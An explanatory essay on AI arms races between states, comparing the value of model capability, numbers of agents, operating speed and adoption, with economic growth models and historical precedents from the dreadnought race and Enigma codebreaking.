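# Arms races between states deploying advanced AI: possession, numbers and speed

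## Background: arms races, deterrence and deployed AI

An arms race is a build-up in which each side adds to its forces because of what the other has or may soon have. Britain and Germany raced to build battleships before the First World War, and the United States and the Soviet Union did the same with nuclear weapons during the Cold War. Many officials now describe the competition between the United States and China over advanced artificial intelligence (AI) in similar terms. It is less clear whether a state would have to have the most capable AI systems, run more of them, run them faster, or put them into use sooner to be ahead.

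States can possess the same AI model but differ in how many copies they run and how fast those copies work. Suppose three states have the same model and use it to run AI agents, where an agent is one running copy of the model that pursues a task over many steps. State A runs 1,000 agents, each completing 100 steps an hour. State B runs 10,000 agents at the same speed. State C runs 1,000 agents, each completing 1,000 steps an hour. Are B and C stronger than A, and at what?

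Whether a state gains more from extra agents or from faster ones depends on the job. Suppose three states use the same AI model. State A runs 1,000 agents that each complete 100 steps an hour, B runs 10,000 agents at the same speed, and C runs 1,000 agents that are ten times faster. If each state has 10,000 short, unrelated jobs of 100 steps each, such as checking 10,000 pieces of software for flaws, A needs ten hours, while B and C need one. If each state instead has a single job of 1,000 steps, and every step needs the result of the one before, C finishes in an hour. A and B both need ten hours, because B can use only one of its agents at a time. If the model can't do the job, no state finishes it.

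N agents working at s steps an hour have a throughput (total work per hour) of N × s, so having ten times as many agents raises throughput as much as making each agent ten times faster. A chain of L steps, each depending on the one before, takes L/s hours, however large N is. This arithmetic leaves out the coordination that real agents need.

### Weights, training and inference

A modern AI model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text or images and produces text or instructions. Billions or even trillions of adjustable numbers, called weights, determine its output for each input. To train the model, the developer runs data through it, measures the error in its output, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error, and repeats this for weeks or months on many thousands of specialised chips. The trained weights are stored as a file. At one byte per weight, a model with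 a trillion weights takes up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

Inference means running the finished model. The chips carry out a new round of calculations with the weights for each fragment of a word the model produces. An agent may need many thousands of these rounds for one task, while ordinary software executes the commands the model writes and feeds back the results. A developer pays for training once per model, but pays for inference for every hour that each agent runs.

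Possession of an advanced AI model spreads much more easily than the capacity to run many copies of it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that AI companies cannot currently stop a determined state from stealing their model weights, and that a thief with the skill to use and improve the model could erase a long lead. Theft is sometimes unnecessary, because most of China's AI companies release their best models for anyone to download, as the careers and AI-risk organisation 80,000 Hours notes in *China's AI runs on American chips*. But neither a thief nor a downloader gets the chips needed to run the model, so a state could match its rival's best model overnight and still run only a tenth as many agents.

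### Capability, number, operating speed and adoption

Capability is what a state's best system can do. Analysts usually express a capability lead in months. According to 80,000 Hours, China's best models score about as well on tests as American models did six and a half months earlier, even though the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power. A state can evidently have a very large advantage in computing power but only a modest one in capability.

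Extra copies can make up for some missing capability. If each agent solves a problem with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n agents solves it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1 per cent, ten agents have roughly a 10 per cent chance and a hundred have a 63 per cent chance. If p is zero, adding agents doesn't help. Copies of one model also tend to fail on the same problems, so the formula overstates their chance of success. Someone also has to pick out the right answer, which is easy for attack software, because it either works or doesn't, but hard for a war plan.

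Number means how many deployed systems, or AI systems in actual use, a state has. These are agents running at one moment or drones and other autonomous weapons in the field. Chips and electricity limit how many agents a state can run, and factories limit how many drones it can field. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a sceptical view that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons. They give Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe's work on earlier general-purpose technologies as an example of this view. On this view, a highly capable model helps only as fast as manufacturing can turn its output into hardware.

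People use "speed" to mean several things. An agent's operating speed is its serial speed, the rate at which it works through steps that must follow one another. For a military force, the relevant measure is the decision cycle, the time from observing something to acting on it. A chip that runs a model ten times faster may barely shorten the decision cycle, because drones fly no faster and a general may not read the model's analysis until the next morning.

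The general's delay is in adoption, the organisational work of turning an available technology into forces that can use it. Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, put adoption near the centre of his department's AI strategy in January 2026. He told his commanders to treat "cycle time and adoption rates as decisive variables", according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*.

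People easily confuse these quantities. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian recounts asking people in Washington how large a lead over China would be enough, and getting no clear answer. Qian attributes this partly to Americans mistaking Chinese resources for useful capabilities. There may also be more than one race. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as competing along other dimensions of progress because of Beijing's policy and constraints on their industry.

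### The security dilemma, deterrence and second strike

A state can set off an arms race without wanting war. In his standard 1978 account, the political scientist Robert Jervis called it a security dilemma when the steps a state takes to protect itself make others less safe. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, gives an example from the First World War, when fear of French work on poison gas helped to push Germany towards chemical weapons. Soldiers on both sides suffered more, without either side gaining much. Scharre also cites Charles Glaser's objection that making a rival less safe is not bad in itself, and may even discourage the rival from attacking. The harm comes when the rival's response leaves the first state no better off than before, or worse off.

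AI may worsen the dilemma because it is very hard for outsiders to measure. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI cannot be counted the way planes and missiles can, and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise. Two governments could look at the same evidence and each conclude that it would win.

Deterrence is persuading an opponent not to attack by threatening a response that would harm it more than the attack could benefit it. The United States tried to deter a Soviet invasion of Western Europe by threatening nuclear retaliation. A first strike is a surprise attack that aims to destroy the opponent's weapons before they can be launched, such as an American salvo against China's missile silos. A state has a secure second strike if it could absorb such an attack and still inflict unacceptable damage in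 retaliation.

*Американският изкуствен интелект може да унищожи китайските ядрени ракети*, an article on the Bulgarian site Actualno, relays a *New York Times* report that Xi Jinping began expanding China's nuclear forces about a decade ago so that enough weapons could survive a first strike. China has since built about 320 silos and test-fired a long-range missile from a submarine. The Federation of American Scientists puts its stockpile at about 620 warheads. If an attack destroyed 99 per cent of them, six would remain, which is enough to destroy several cities. According to the same report, Chinese military researchers still worry that American AI will make the missiles easier to find.

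### Degrees of advantage

Writers who say that AI will give a state "an advantage" can mean very different things. The smallest is an edge in one battle, which a unit may win because its drones find targets sooner than the enemy's. A larger advantage is general military superiority, which means the state can expect to win most conventional fights against a given rival, as the United States could against Iraq in 1991. The largest is the power to coerce, which means making another government give way by threat alone. Military superiority does not automatically bring this power, because a weaker state with nuclear weapons can refuse and threaten to retaliate.

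The extreme case is a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as a superiority, technological and otherwise, "sufficient to enable [one] to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum). *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) instead defines it as a state's ability to secure its preferred outcomes across all levers of power and keep that position indefinitely. The requirement of permanence matters because a state with a six-month capability lead might be dominant for only those six months. That would meet Bostrom's definition if the state used the time to take over, but would otherwise achieve little. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) uses the related term "strategic monopoly" for a position that overturns the nuclear balance and leaves rivals subject to one state's will.

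The threat of retaliation makes the upper degrees of advantage hard to reach. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) examines the claim that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, would bring a "decisive military advantage" over every state without it. This would require the AI to undermine a nuclear power's ability to credibly threaten retaliation. *Demonstrating Restraint* sets a similar condition for decisive strategic advantage: the harm that the leading state expects from a retaliatory attack must fall below a disastrous level, and several demanding technical conditions would have to hold at once. So a state could have ten times as many agents and drones as its rival, win every conventional engagement, and still lack a decisive strategic advantage.

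### Whether "arms race" fits AI

The US Department of War (2026) memorandum setting out the strategy mentioned above calls the military's transformation by AI "a race". The White House had already titled its 2025 AI plan "Winning the Race". Scholars mostly resist the stronger phrase "arms race", though some of their reasons are better than others.

Scharre argues that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internal combustion engine, not a weapon, and that its largest long-run effect on national power may come through civilian productivity. He then applies a test from Michael Wallace, who in 1979 reserved the term "arms race" for rivals of roughly equal strength whose military spending grows abnormally fast at the same time because of their rivalry. Normal growth was 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, while growth in an arms race exceeds 10 per cent and can reach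 20 or 25. Scharre allows that the United States and China arguably meet Wallace's other conditions, but they fail on spending, since military AI took up less than 1 per cent of the US defence budget in the estimate he cites for fiscal 2020.

The argument from spending looks weaker than the argument from general purpose, partly because the figure is old and partly because military budgets exclude any build-up that private firms pay for. Scharre anticipates this second objection and answers that most private AI investment does not go into weapons. That is a fair description of what investors intend. But chips, unlike battleships, can switch uses, and those that serve office workers one week could run military agents the next.

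In *AI and Arms Races*, written for the Center for European Policy Analysis, a think tank, James Lewis argues that earlier arms races were easier to measure. Anyone could count battleships or bombs, though the count did not show whether a navy could use them well. For AI there are many statistics but little agreement on which of them matter. Possessing advanced AI also does not guarantee a strategic advantage, because many difficult steps lie between software and results.

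Some critics also reject the word "race". In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that a race needs a finish line and that AI has none. Knowledge also leaks, so a leader's progress can help its competitors advance. For example, the American company OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable one four months later. Arbel and Tokson think the only lasting victory would be to disable the rival permanently, by conquest or by a threat of annihilation. This is close to what is meant by decisive strategic advantage, so the dispute over the word is partly about whether any state could gain such an advantage.

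Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also link races to decisive strategic advantage. They argue that a race has a goal, which is why nobody runs a GDP race, and that such an advantage could be one. In 2025 they denied that states were racing towards artificial general intelligence, AI that matches the most competent humans at every cognitive task. They noted that governments were investing little in frontier AI, talent moved between countries, and many leading models were free to download. In October 2026 they wrote with Rendall that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Arbel and Tokson add that talk of a race can help to start one, since each government reads the other's investment as a sign of hostile intent.

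Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Scholars tend to agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, mainly because AI has so many uses, but they accept that it could include an arms race in military applications. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, think arms race dynamics can already be observed, as AI that armies have tested in smaller wars spreads to other states. Even Scharre concedes something like an "arms race in speed", similar to what biologists describe between predator and prey, because each side automates in response to the other and neither ends up ahead.

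Questions about the value of possession, numbers and speed concern the narrower, military competition. This competition covers the agents and autonomous weapons that states use against each other, and the models and chips they depend on. Firms' competition for customers matters here mainly because it produces those models and chips. Which side would have the advantage depends little on whether military budgets ever pass Wallace's 10 per cent.

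## Does having the most advanced AI first decide the contest?

Many people who want their country to race towards advanced AI think possession decides the contest. In their view, the first state with a sufficiently capable model, running as agents in its data centres, would gain the decisive strategic advantage that Bostrom described in 2014. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay series that has reportedly been influential in US policy circles, applies this idea to the United States and China. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call this view the "dominance doctrine". They point out that its proponents also assume the winner can control its own AI.

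The case rests on three premises:

1. Some level of AI is enough to overwhelm anyone whose AI is less capable.
2. The leading state stays ahead for long enough to benefit.
3. It can turn its lead into power before its rivals catch up or intervene.

How long a state's lead must last depends on how the state would use it. A state that could disable its rival's forces in a week would need only a very short lead, while one that first had to build a new industrial economy might need a decade.

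### How far ahead a state would have to be

Aschenbrenner reasons from the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and had time to dig in, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery. But the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. It won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to do the work of billions of scientists and engineers, compressing a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that pace, a lead of two or three years would be worth as much as the coalition's lead of 20 to 30 years.

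The Gulf War is good evidence that a large technological lead wins conventional battles. It is weaker evidence that merely having the most advanced AI would be enough to win, because the coalition's lead consisted of guided bombs, sensors and tanks that factories had already built. Aschenbrenner cautiously suggests that the first superintelligences might be enough even before anyone deployed them widely, for example by hacking a rival's military and shutting it down. Most of the other examples he gives, such as billions of drones and thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile, would have to be manufactured.

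Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any single level of AI capability would overwhelm every level below it, including the one just before. People who favour racing seem to expect such a level, but progress may be continuous enough that level 30, say, could dominate level 15 without dominating level 29. In that case, the size of a state's lead would matter, and reaching a particular level first would settle very little.

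The gap between two states' AI depends on both the lead in months and the pace of progress. If AI advances by v levels a month, a state that leads by m months is m × v levels ahead. With a six-month lead and one level a month, a state at level 30 faces a rival at level 24. To get a gap of 15 levels, it would need either a 15-month lead at the same pace or a six-month lead with progress at 2.5 levels a month. Nobody knows how many levels a state would need, or how to measure them. But the formula shows why people who agree that the lead is about six months can disagree about whether it matters. Those who expect progress to accelerate think a six-month lead will soon amount to many more levels.

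Particular jobs could still have thresholds. For example, an attack on a well-protected network might fail at level 29 and succeed at level 30. But to win a whole contest between states this way, the leader would have to cross many such thresholds at about the same time, and act before its rival crossed them too.

### How long the leader stays ahead

80,000 Hours reports a short American lead of about six and a half months. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the American company that makes the Claude models, puts the US lead at "at least several months" and calls such estimates uncertain. Anthropic is an interested party, since it competes with Chinese developers and wants the US government to tighten export controls on chips and act against the copying of its models. It thinks these measures could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. It considers capability the most important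 part of the competition, but concedes that China could make up for slightly weaker models by adopting them faster.

Amadori and colleagues quote a pitch deck in which Anthropic told investors, more boldly, that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in later cycles. It is too early to judge this prediction, but a lead of several months in mid-2026 counts against it.

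One reason for the short lead is distillation. A developer sends a leading model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers, without needing the leading model's weights. Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to do this, and of using restricted American chips that they smuggle in or rent in data centres abroad. These accusations come from a competitor, although OpenAI and Google have also condemned the practice. Distillation is hard to prevent completely because anyone who buys access to a model can collect its answers.

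Stealing the leader's model weights would close the gap faster. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a scale of five security levels, the highest of which would withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. Experts generally place AI companies at level two or three, and the companies could not reach four or five within a few months. A state that stole the leader's best model every six months would never be much more than six months behind, however much the leader spent on research. It would still have less computing power to run the model on, as in the *AI 2027* scenario.

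Aschenbrenner largely agrees. In 2024 he thought that better algorithms might soon be worth as much to American companies as a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times larger, but he expected China to steal them unless security improved very soon. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite an argument by Brundage and Werner that catching up with the frontier costs less than pushing it forward, because extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns.

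But this could change if AI does the research that produces better AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models this as a set of feedback loops. The strength of a loop depends on its elasticities, where an elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1 per cent. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1 per cent better AI produces 0.5 per cent more research, and 1 per cent more research produces 0.8 per cent better AI. Multiplying these elasticities gives 0.4, so an initial improvement of 1 per cent leads to a further 0.4 per cent, then 0.16 per cent, and so on, and the total levels off at about 1.67 per cent. If the product were 1.2, each round would be larger than the last, and progress would accelerate without any further push.

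Cunningham and colleagues conclude from a rough calculation that the feedback loops are not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration by themselves, but seem to be getting stronger. They also say AI might get better at AI research benchmarks without getting better at other valuable work. A state whose lead widened only in this way would have excellent research agents but gain little else from them.

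Even a temporary speed-up in AI progress would make a short lead more valuable. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, uses estimates by Eth and Davidson. They estimate that recent progress in AI software has been equivalent to doubling the available computing power every six months, and think that automating AI research could make this three to six times faster. A rival six months behind in software is now one doubling behind, a factor of 2. After six months at three times the pace, a rival still six months behind would be three doublings behind, a factor of 8. At six times the pace, it would be six doublings behind, a factor of 64.

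This also makes theft more tempting, because a state that stole an automated researcher could use it to speed up its own research. Aschenbrenner fears that China might then overtake the United States by taking less care over safety.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Even if the leader stays ahead, it still has to turn better AI into power, and its rivals could sabotage or even bomb its data centres before it succeeds. Anthropic claims that a state could field some new military capabilities, such as better coordination of drones, within weeks of a model acquiring them. Capabilities that needed new factories would take much longer.

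Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), which he describes as speculative, considers how the leading state might peacefully outgrow the others until it produced more than 99 per cent of world output. This could not happen with the roughly exponential growth of recent history, in which a country's output rises by a constant percentage each year. If one economy is 50 per cent larger than another and both grow at 3 per cent a year, the larger one stays 1.5 times as large and the smaller one stays about 14 years behind.

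Davidson thinks that AGI could make growth speed up over time, though he notes that most economists don't expect it to accelerate growth significantly. A country could use its output to make more labour, in the form of AI agents and robots, and the extra labour would produce more output. In symbols, dY/dt = cY^(1+ε), where Y is output, t is time in years and c is a constant. The growth rate is then cY^ε. If ε is zero, every economy grows at the rate c, but if ε is above zero, larger economies grow faster. Davidson's charts use ε = 1, which gives Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − cY₀t), where Y₀ is output at the start.

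If the leader starts with an output of 1.5, the follower starts with 1, and c is 0.02, the leader initially grows at 3 per cent and the follower at 2 per cent.

| Year | Leader's output | Leader's annual growth rate | Follower's output | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 3% | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 3.75 | 7.5% | 1.67 | 2.25 |
| 30 | 15 | 30% | 2.5 | 6 |
| 33 | 150 | 300% | 2.94 | 51 |

The follower is always about 17 years behind, but those 17 years contain more and more growth. Under the formula, the leader's output becomes infinite shortly after year 33, so something would have to slow it down before then. Davidson's argument requires growth to become very fast first. In his example, once output doubles every two years, the leader's 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, or a factor of 128.

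A six-month lead gives a far smaller advantage. Davidson estimates that factories, robots and other physical capital would double about once a year soon after AGI. If output doubled at the same rate and two economies followed the same path six months apart, the leader's economy would be only 1.4 times as large as the follower's. It would be 128 times as large only if output doubled every 26 days. He thinks it plausible that technology will eventually allow doublings within weeks, but the leader would gain that advantage only if the follower were still six months behind by then.

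Davidson does a similar calculation for a company with $1 trillion of physical capital and nine months before its rivals catch up in AI. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion, so the company would have to double its capital every month to match it in that time. Davidson would bet against this happening immediately after AGI, though he later decided it was more plausible after a burst of AI self-improvement.

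Countries that trade with one another grow like a single large economy, so a leading country has to start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. If the United States had 25 per cent and refused to trade, a bloc with the other 75 per cent would outgrow it. Davidson thinks that AI could take the United States past half, and points out that Britain's share of world output rose from 1 to 8 per cent between 1500 and 1900. If American output, now about a third of everyone else's combined, rose eightfold relative to theirs, the United States would have 72 per cent of the total. However, Britain's rise took four centuries and started from a much smaller share. The United States could also form a bloc with its allies, but Davidson's figures for the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia add up to only about 50.5 per cent.

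A country that cut itself off would also hurt its own economy. The United States would have to work out for itself how to build the machines that the Dutch company ASML makes for printing advanced chips. Davidson imagines a sudden break that temporarily cuts output everywhere to a third of its previous level. He thinks a country might accept this if its economy would then double every year or faster, although he finds a gradual separation more plausible.

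He finds copying the hardest objection to answer. American AI would be most valuable when combined with workers, machines and raw materials, most of which are in other countries. American companies would therefore compete to sell AI services to, say, German manufacturers, and many of the new robots would be in Germany. To keep the technology at home, the US government would have to ban many profitable sales.

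Whether one country could outgrow the world depends heavily on how long it can keep other countries from getting similar AI. Suppose AI advanced the leader's technology 100 times faster than usual. Foreign engineers without comparable AI who needed a year to take apart a new robot and reproduce it would finish a century of normal progress behind. But if they had AI that was six months behind and still very capable, they could copy much faster. A company like ASML could also reject the leader's terms and wait six months to deal with a rival.

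Members of a bloc might also decide not to try to outgrow everyone else, for fear that some of them would later be left behind in the same way. If 51 out of 100 people with equal shares could outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later outgrow the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a common ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country's government could stop part of its economy from breaking away.

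His conclusion holds only if the country or bloc has more than half of world output, accepts lower income for a time, and makes a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He sees the export controls on AI chips as the beginning of such an effort. He also leaves out military intervention, although nuclear weapons already allow North Korea to resist countries with vastly larger economies.

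### When early leads last

Sytsma builds copying into the model from the start. Two blocs, a leader and a follower, differ in the quality of their AI, in how widely they deploy it, and in their hardware. Write x for the gap in quality and z for the gap in deployment. Both are logarithms of ratios, so adding a fixed amount to a gap multiplies the ratio. If hardware is plentiful and the leader's initial head start is over, the gaps change as follows:

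dx/dt = λ₁x + βz

dz/dt = ρx + λ₂z

The number λ₁ is the effect of the quality gap on its own growth. It is negative if the follower catches up by copying, and positive if better AI speeds up AI research enough to widen the gap. The number λ₂ is the effect of the deployment gap on its own growth, β is how much AI improves through use, and ρ is how strongly better AI encourages wider use. The lead dies out if λ₁ + λ₂ is negative and λ₁λ₂ is larger than βρ.

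Suppose each gap would shrink at 20 per cent a year if left alone, so that λ₁ and λ₂ are both −0.2 and their product is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01, which is less than 0.04, and the follower catches up. If both are 0.3, their product is 0.09, which is more than 0.04, and the lead grows even though the follower keeps copying. A lasting lead therefore doesn't require AI that improves itself. When hardware is scarce, investment can create a similar loop, in which the leader spends its higher income on chips, deploys more AI on them, learns from using it and earns still more.

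Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges, giving the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. A longer head start made the gap larger but had little effect on whether it closed. The lead tended to die out in about a fifth of the simulations, whatever the head start. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. Among simulations where investment responded quickly, the share reaching that gap rose from 46 per cent with a three-month head start to 62 per cent with a 24-month one.

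These shares depend on the chosen ranges, so they are not probabilities. Sytsma let λ₁ take any value between −0.3 and 0.5 with equal likelihood, which means that AI improved itself in roughly five out of eight runs by assumption. AI improved itself in 1,942 of the 2,024 runs that reached the hundredfold gap. Roughly 78 per cent of the runs with self-improvement reached that gap, compared with 5 per cent of those without it. The top of the range also rests partly on a guess that the leader would keep a quarter of any speed-up to itself after rivals had copied the rest. In this model, self-improvement matters far more than a few extra months of lead, and Cunningham and colleagues think that it is not yet self-sustaining.

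Even with self-improvement, the leader took about ten years on average to reach the hundredfold gap. Sytsma let the follower act once the leader's income was five times its own. Strong measures to restrict the leader's chips and slow its expansion prevented the hundredfold gap in 93 per cent of the cases without self-improvement, but in only 12 per cent of the cases with it. The model leaves out alliances and assumes that AI can replace any human worker. Sytsma also stresses that such economic dominance does not by itself give a state the power to coerce others.

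### What a winner would do with a temporary lead

If economic dominance takes ten years and the lead in AI lasts one or two, the winner needs a plan for the time in between. The writer Gwern puts this problem to advocates of racing in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*. Suppose the United States reaches AGI a year before China. China now knows that AGI is possible, knows more about how to build it, and declares a national emergency to catch up. The United States could hack China's AI programmes on a huge scale, seek a ban and enforce it with air strikes, sell or give China access, or enjoy a year of very fast growth until China's systems arrive. Gwern asks advocates which of these they would choose, and why they think a government would go through with it. Gwern doesn't accept "Ask the AGIs" as an answer, because the AGIs would face the same options that the government was unwilling to take.

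Some uses of a temporary lead have lasting effects. Anthropic reports that the makers of the Firefox browser, who had early access to its Mythos Preview model, fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Those bugs will stay fixed after rivals have a similar model. Davidson suggests, far more ambitiously, that a leader could claim most of the solar system's energy while ahead, although he isn't sure it could take more than its share.

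Aschenbrenner would use part of the lead for safety, such as by pausing for six months to make sure the AI was under control. He would also offer China a deal, which Amadori and colleagues quote. The United States would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promise not to interfere in China's affairs, and in return China would accept a non-proliferation regime. Aschenbrenner expects China to agree because it would know that it could not win, but a government that expected to have its own AGI within a year would not have that reason to agree.

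## Earlier races: battleships, codebreaking machines and atomic bombs

States have held temporary leads in military technology before. Britain had the only modern battleships for about two years, and the United States had the only atomic bombs for four. Poland could read German military messages for more than six years before it told its allies how. In each case another country eventually had the same technology, and much then depended on how many ships, machines or bombs each country could build.

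### Dreadnoughts, 1906 to 1914

Germany began a large naval build-up with laws in 1898 and 1900. According to 1914-1918-Online's *The Making of a Naval Race*, Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who planned it, wanted two large warships for every three British ones, enough for a real chance in a defensive war in the North Sea. He also hoped such a fleet would pressure Britain to accept Germany as an equal world power.

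In December 1906 the Royal Navy commissioned HMS *Dreadnought*, 14 months after starting work on it. It had ten 12-inch guns, far more than earlier battleships carried, and steam turbines that drove it at 21 knots. It made all older battleships second-rate, including those of Britain, which had the most. Ross (2004), in *Dreadnought*, writes that the ship reset the naval race to zero, and that the British accepted this because they expected to build faster than the Germans.

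History Learning's *The Naval Race 1906 to 1914*, a page on a popular history site, lists how many dreadnoughts each navy gained each year. The totals and ratios below come from adding up those yearly figures.

| Year | New British ships | New German ships | British total | German total | British ships per German ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1906 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | – |
| 1907 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 | – |
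| 1908 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 1909 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 7 | 1.1 |
| 1910 | 3 | 1 | 11 | 8 | 1.4 |
| 1911 | 5 | 3 | 16 | 11 | 1.5 |
| 1912 | 3 | 2 | 19 | 13 | 1.5 |

By 1909 Britain's head start had almost gone. Parliament had approved only two capital ships, the largest class of warship, for 1908–09. According to the military history site Weapons and Warfare, Parliament then approved eight for the following year, four of which it would cancel if Germany agreed to negotiate. Britain would settle for 60 per cent more capital ships than Germany, but Tirpitz would accept only a third more. By May 1910 Britain had laid down all eight. Several had 13.5-inch guns, so the new ships were better as well as more numerous.

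Germany gave way even though by 1912 it had 13 dreadnoughts to Britain's 19, slightly better than Tirpitz's ratio of two to three. Britain gained another seven in 1913, for a total of 26. To keep the ratio, Germany would have needed 18, or five new ships in a single year. A proposed naval law called for four a year, and History Learning reports that Germany could not afford even that.

Britain had also improved its position in the North Sea by moving existing ships there. History of War's *German Battleship Classes of the First World War* counts 16 British battleships in home waters at the start of 1904 and 25 at the end of 1905. An agreement with France had left Britain free to concentrate on Germany. Tirpitz's plan depended on how many ships Britain could spare to fight Germany, and Britain could raise that number much faster by moving ships than by building them.

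Being first with the dreadnought therefore gave Britain a lead of about two years, after which shipyards and money mattered more. A new AI model can also devalue older ones, including the leader's own. But Britain could not turn its old battleships into dreadnoughts, while a state can load a new model onto the chips it already has. The state with more computing power therefore keeps that advantage unless the new model needs a different kind of chip. Stealing complete plans for HMS *Dreadnought* would also have helped Germany less than stealing model weights helps a state, because Germany would still have had years of building to do.

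### Codebreaking machines, 1938 to 1945

The contest over German radio messages is a closer precedent for a race in computing power, because a country could know how to break the cipher without having enough machines to do it.

German forces enciphered their messages on the Enigma, a machine with a keyboard and three wired rotors. The rotors turned as the operator typed, which changed how the machine replaced each letter. The three rotors could go into the machine in six orders, and each rotor had 26 positions, giving 6 × 26 × 26 × 26, or 105,456, possible settings (Rejewski, 1980, *An Application of the Theory of Permutations in Breaking the Enigma Cipher*). A plugboard that swapped pairs of letters added many more, but Polish codebreakers found ways to search the rotor settings separately.

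Marian Rejewski, one of three young mathematicians hired by the Polish Cipher Bureau in 1932, worked out the wiring of the Enigma's rotors within months, with the help of documents that a German official had sold to French intelligence. Germany tightened its procedures in September 1938, and the Poles responded with six machines, called *bomby*, that searched the settings automatically. A search by hand could have taken 73 days at one minute per setting. According to *Solving the Enigma* (Wilcox, 2024), a history distributed by the US National Security Agency, the machines and a second method using perforated paper sheets found solutions in two hours or less.

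On 15 December 1938 Germany introduced two more rotors. An Enigma still held three at a time, but operators now chose them from five, which gave 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 possible orders instead of six. Rejewski worked out the wiring of the new rotors as well, thanks to a German mistake, so Poland still had the method. But the search now required sixty linked Enigmas instead of six, and according to Wilcox this was more than the Polish system could handle. For most German military messages, the Poles had to rely on the days when the three original rotors were in use, about one day in ten.

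In July 1939, with a German invasion approaching, the Poles gave Britain and France copies of the Enigma and, at a two-day meeting, the methods they had developed over almost seven years. Britain could assign far more people to the problem. Early in 1940, when both groups were using the perforated sheets, the British found 83% of the daily settings that the two groups recovered, and the Poles, by then exiles in France, found the rest.

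More machines would have helped Poland only for a while, because its methods relied on Germany enciphering each message's starting position twice, a practice Germany largely gave up in May 1940. Gordon Welchman, a mathematician at the British codebreaking centre at Bletchley Park, thought later writers had overrated the *bomba*. In *From Polish Bomba to British Bombe*, Welchman (1986) argues that it was already ineffective by July 1939 and would have been no use to Britain. He thought the Poles' most valuable gifts were the copy of the Enigma and the knowledge that its messages could be broken.

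Britain needed a better method before it could benefit from more machines. Alan Turing designed a method that started from a guess at some of the words in a message. His machine, the bombe, ran through the rotor settings and rejected those that could not have turned the guessed words into the intercepted text. Welchman added a board of wires that reduced the surviving settings from thousands to a few, which staff could check by hand.

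The first bombes with this design reached Bletchley in August 1940. Wilcox reports that each initially took six weeks to build, though the manufacturer later finished one a week and made about 210 during the war. Welchman remembered having only eight to twelve in August 1941. He credits Bletchley's success to treating codebreaking as a kind of production, on a scale that Poland could not have managed. Radio stations, codebreakers, machine operators and intelligence officers had to work together around the clock.

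In February 1942, Germany's submarines switched to an Enigma with a fourth rotor, which multiplied the time needed for a solution by 26. With the same machines, a search that used to take two hours would take 52. The U.S. Navy's *History of the Bombe Project* (1944) states that to keep the search as fast as before, the Allies needed either 26 times as many bombes or bombes that ran 26 times as fast. Adding machines was equivalent to speeding them up because the search could be split into independent parts.

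The British could not read the submarine messages for most of 1942. They regained access that December, before the fast machines were ready, with the help of codebooks that British sailors had taken from a sinking submarine. German operators sent some short weather reports with the fourth rotor in a neutral position, so the older bombes could work on those, and a captured book temporarily removed the need for a large increase in computing power.

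The US Navy chose to build faster machines. It approved the project in September 1942, ran the first two experimental models in May 1943, and had 96 machines in Washington a year later. It had first planned to build 336 bombes, one for each way operators could choose and order three of the German navy's eight main rotors. The number fell partly because analysts found ways to rule out many of these arrangements in advance. Germany had forced its enemies into this 20-month industrial project by adding one rotor, which took very few resources.

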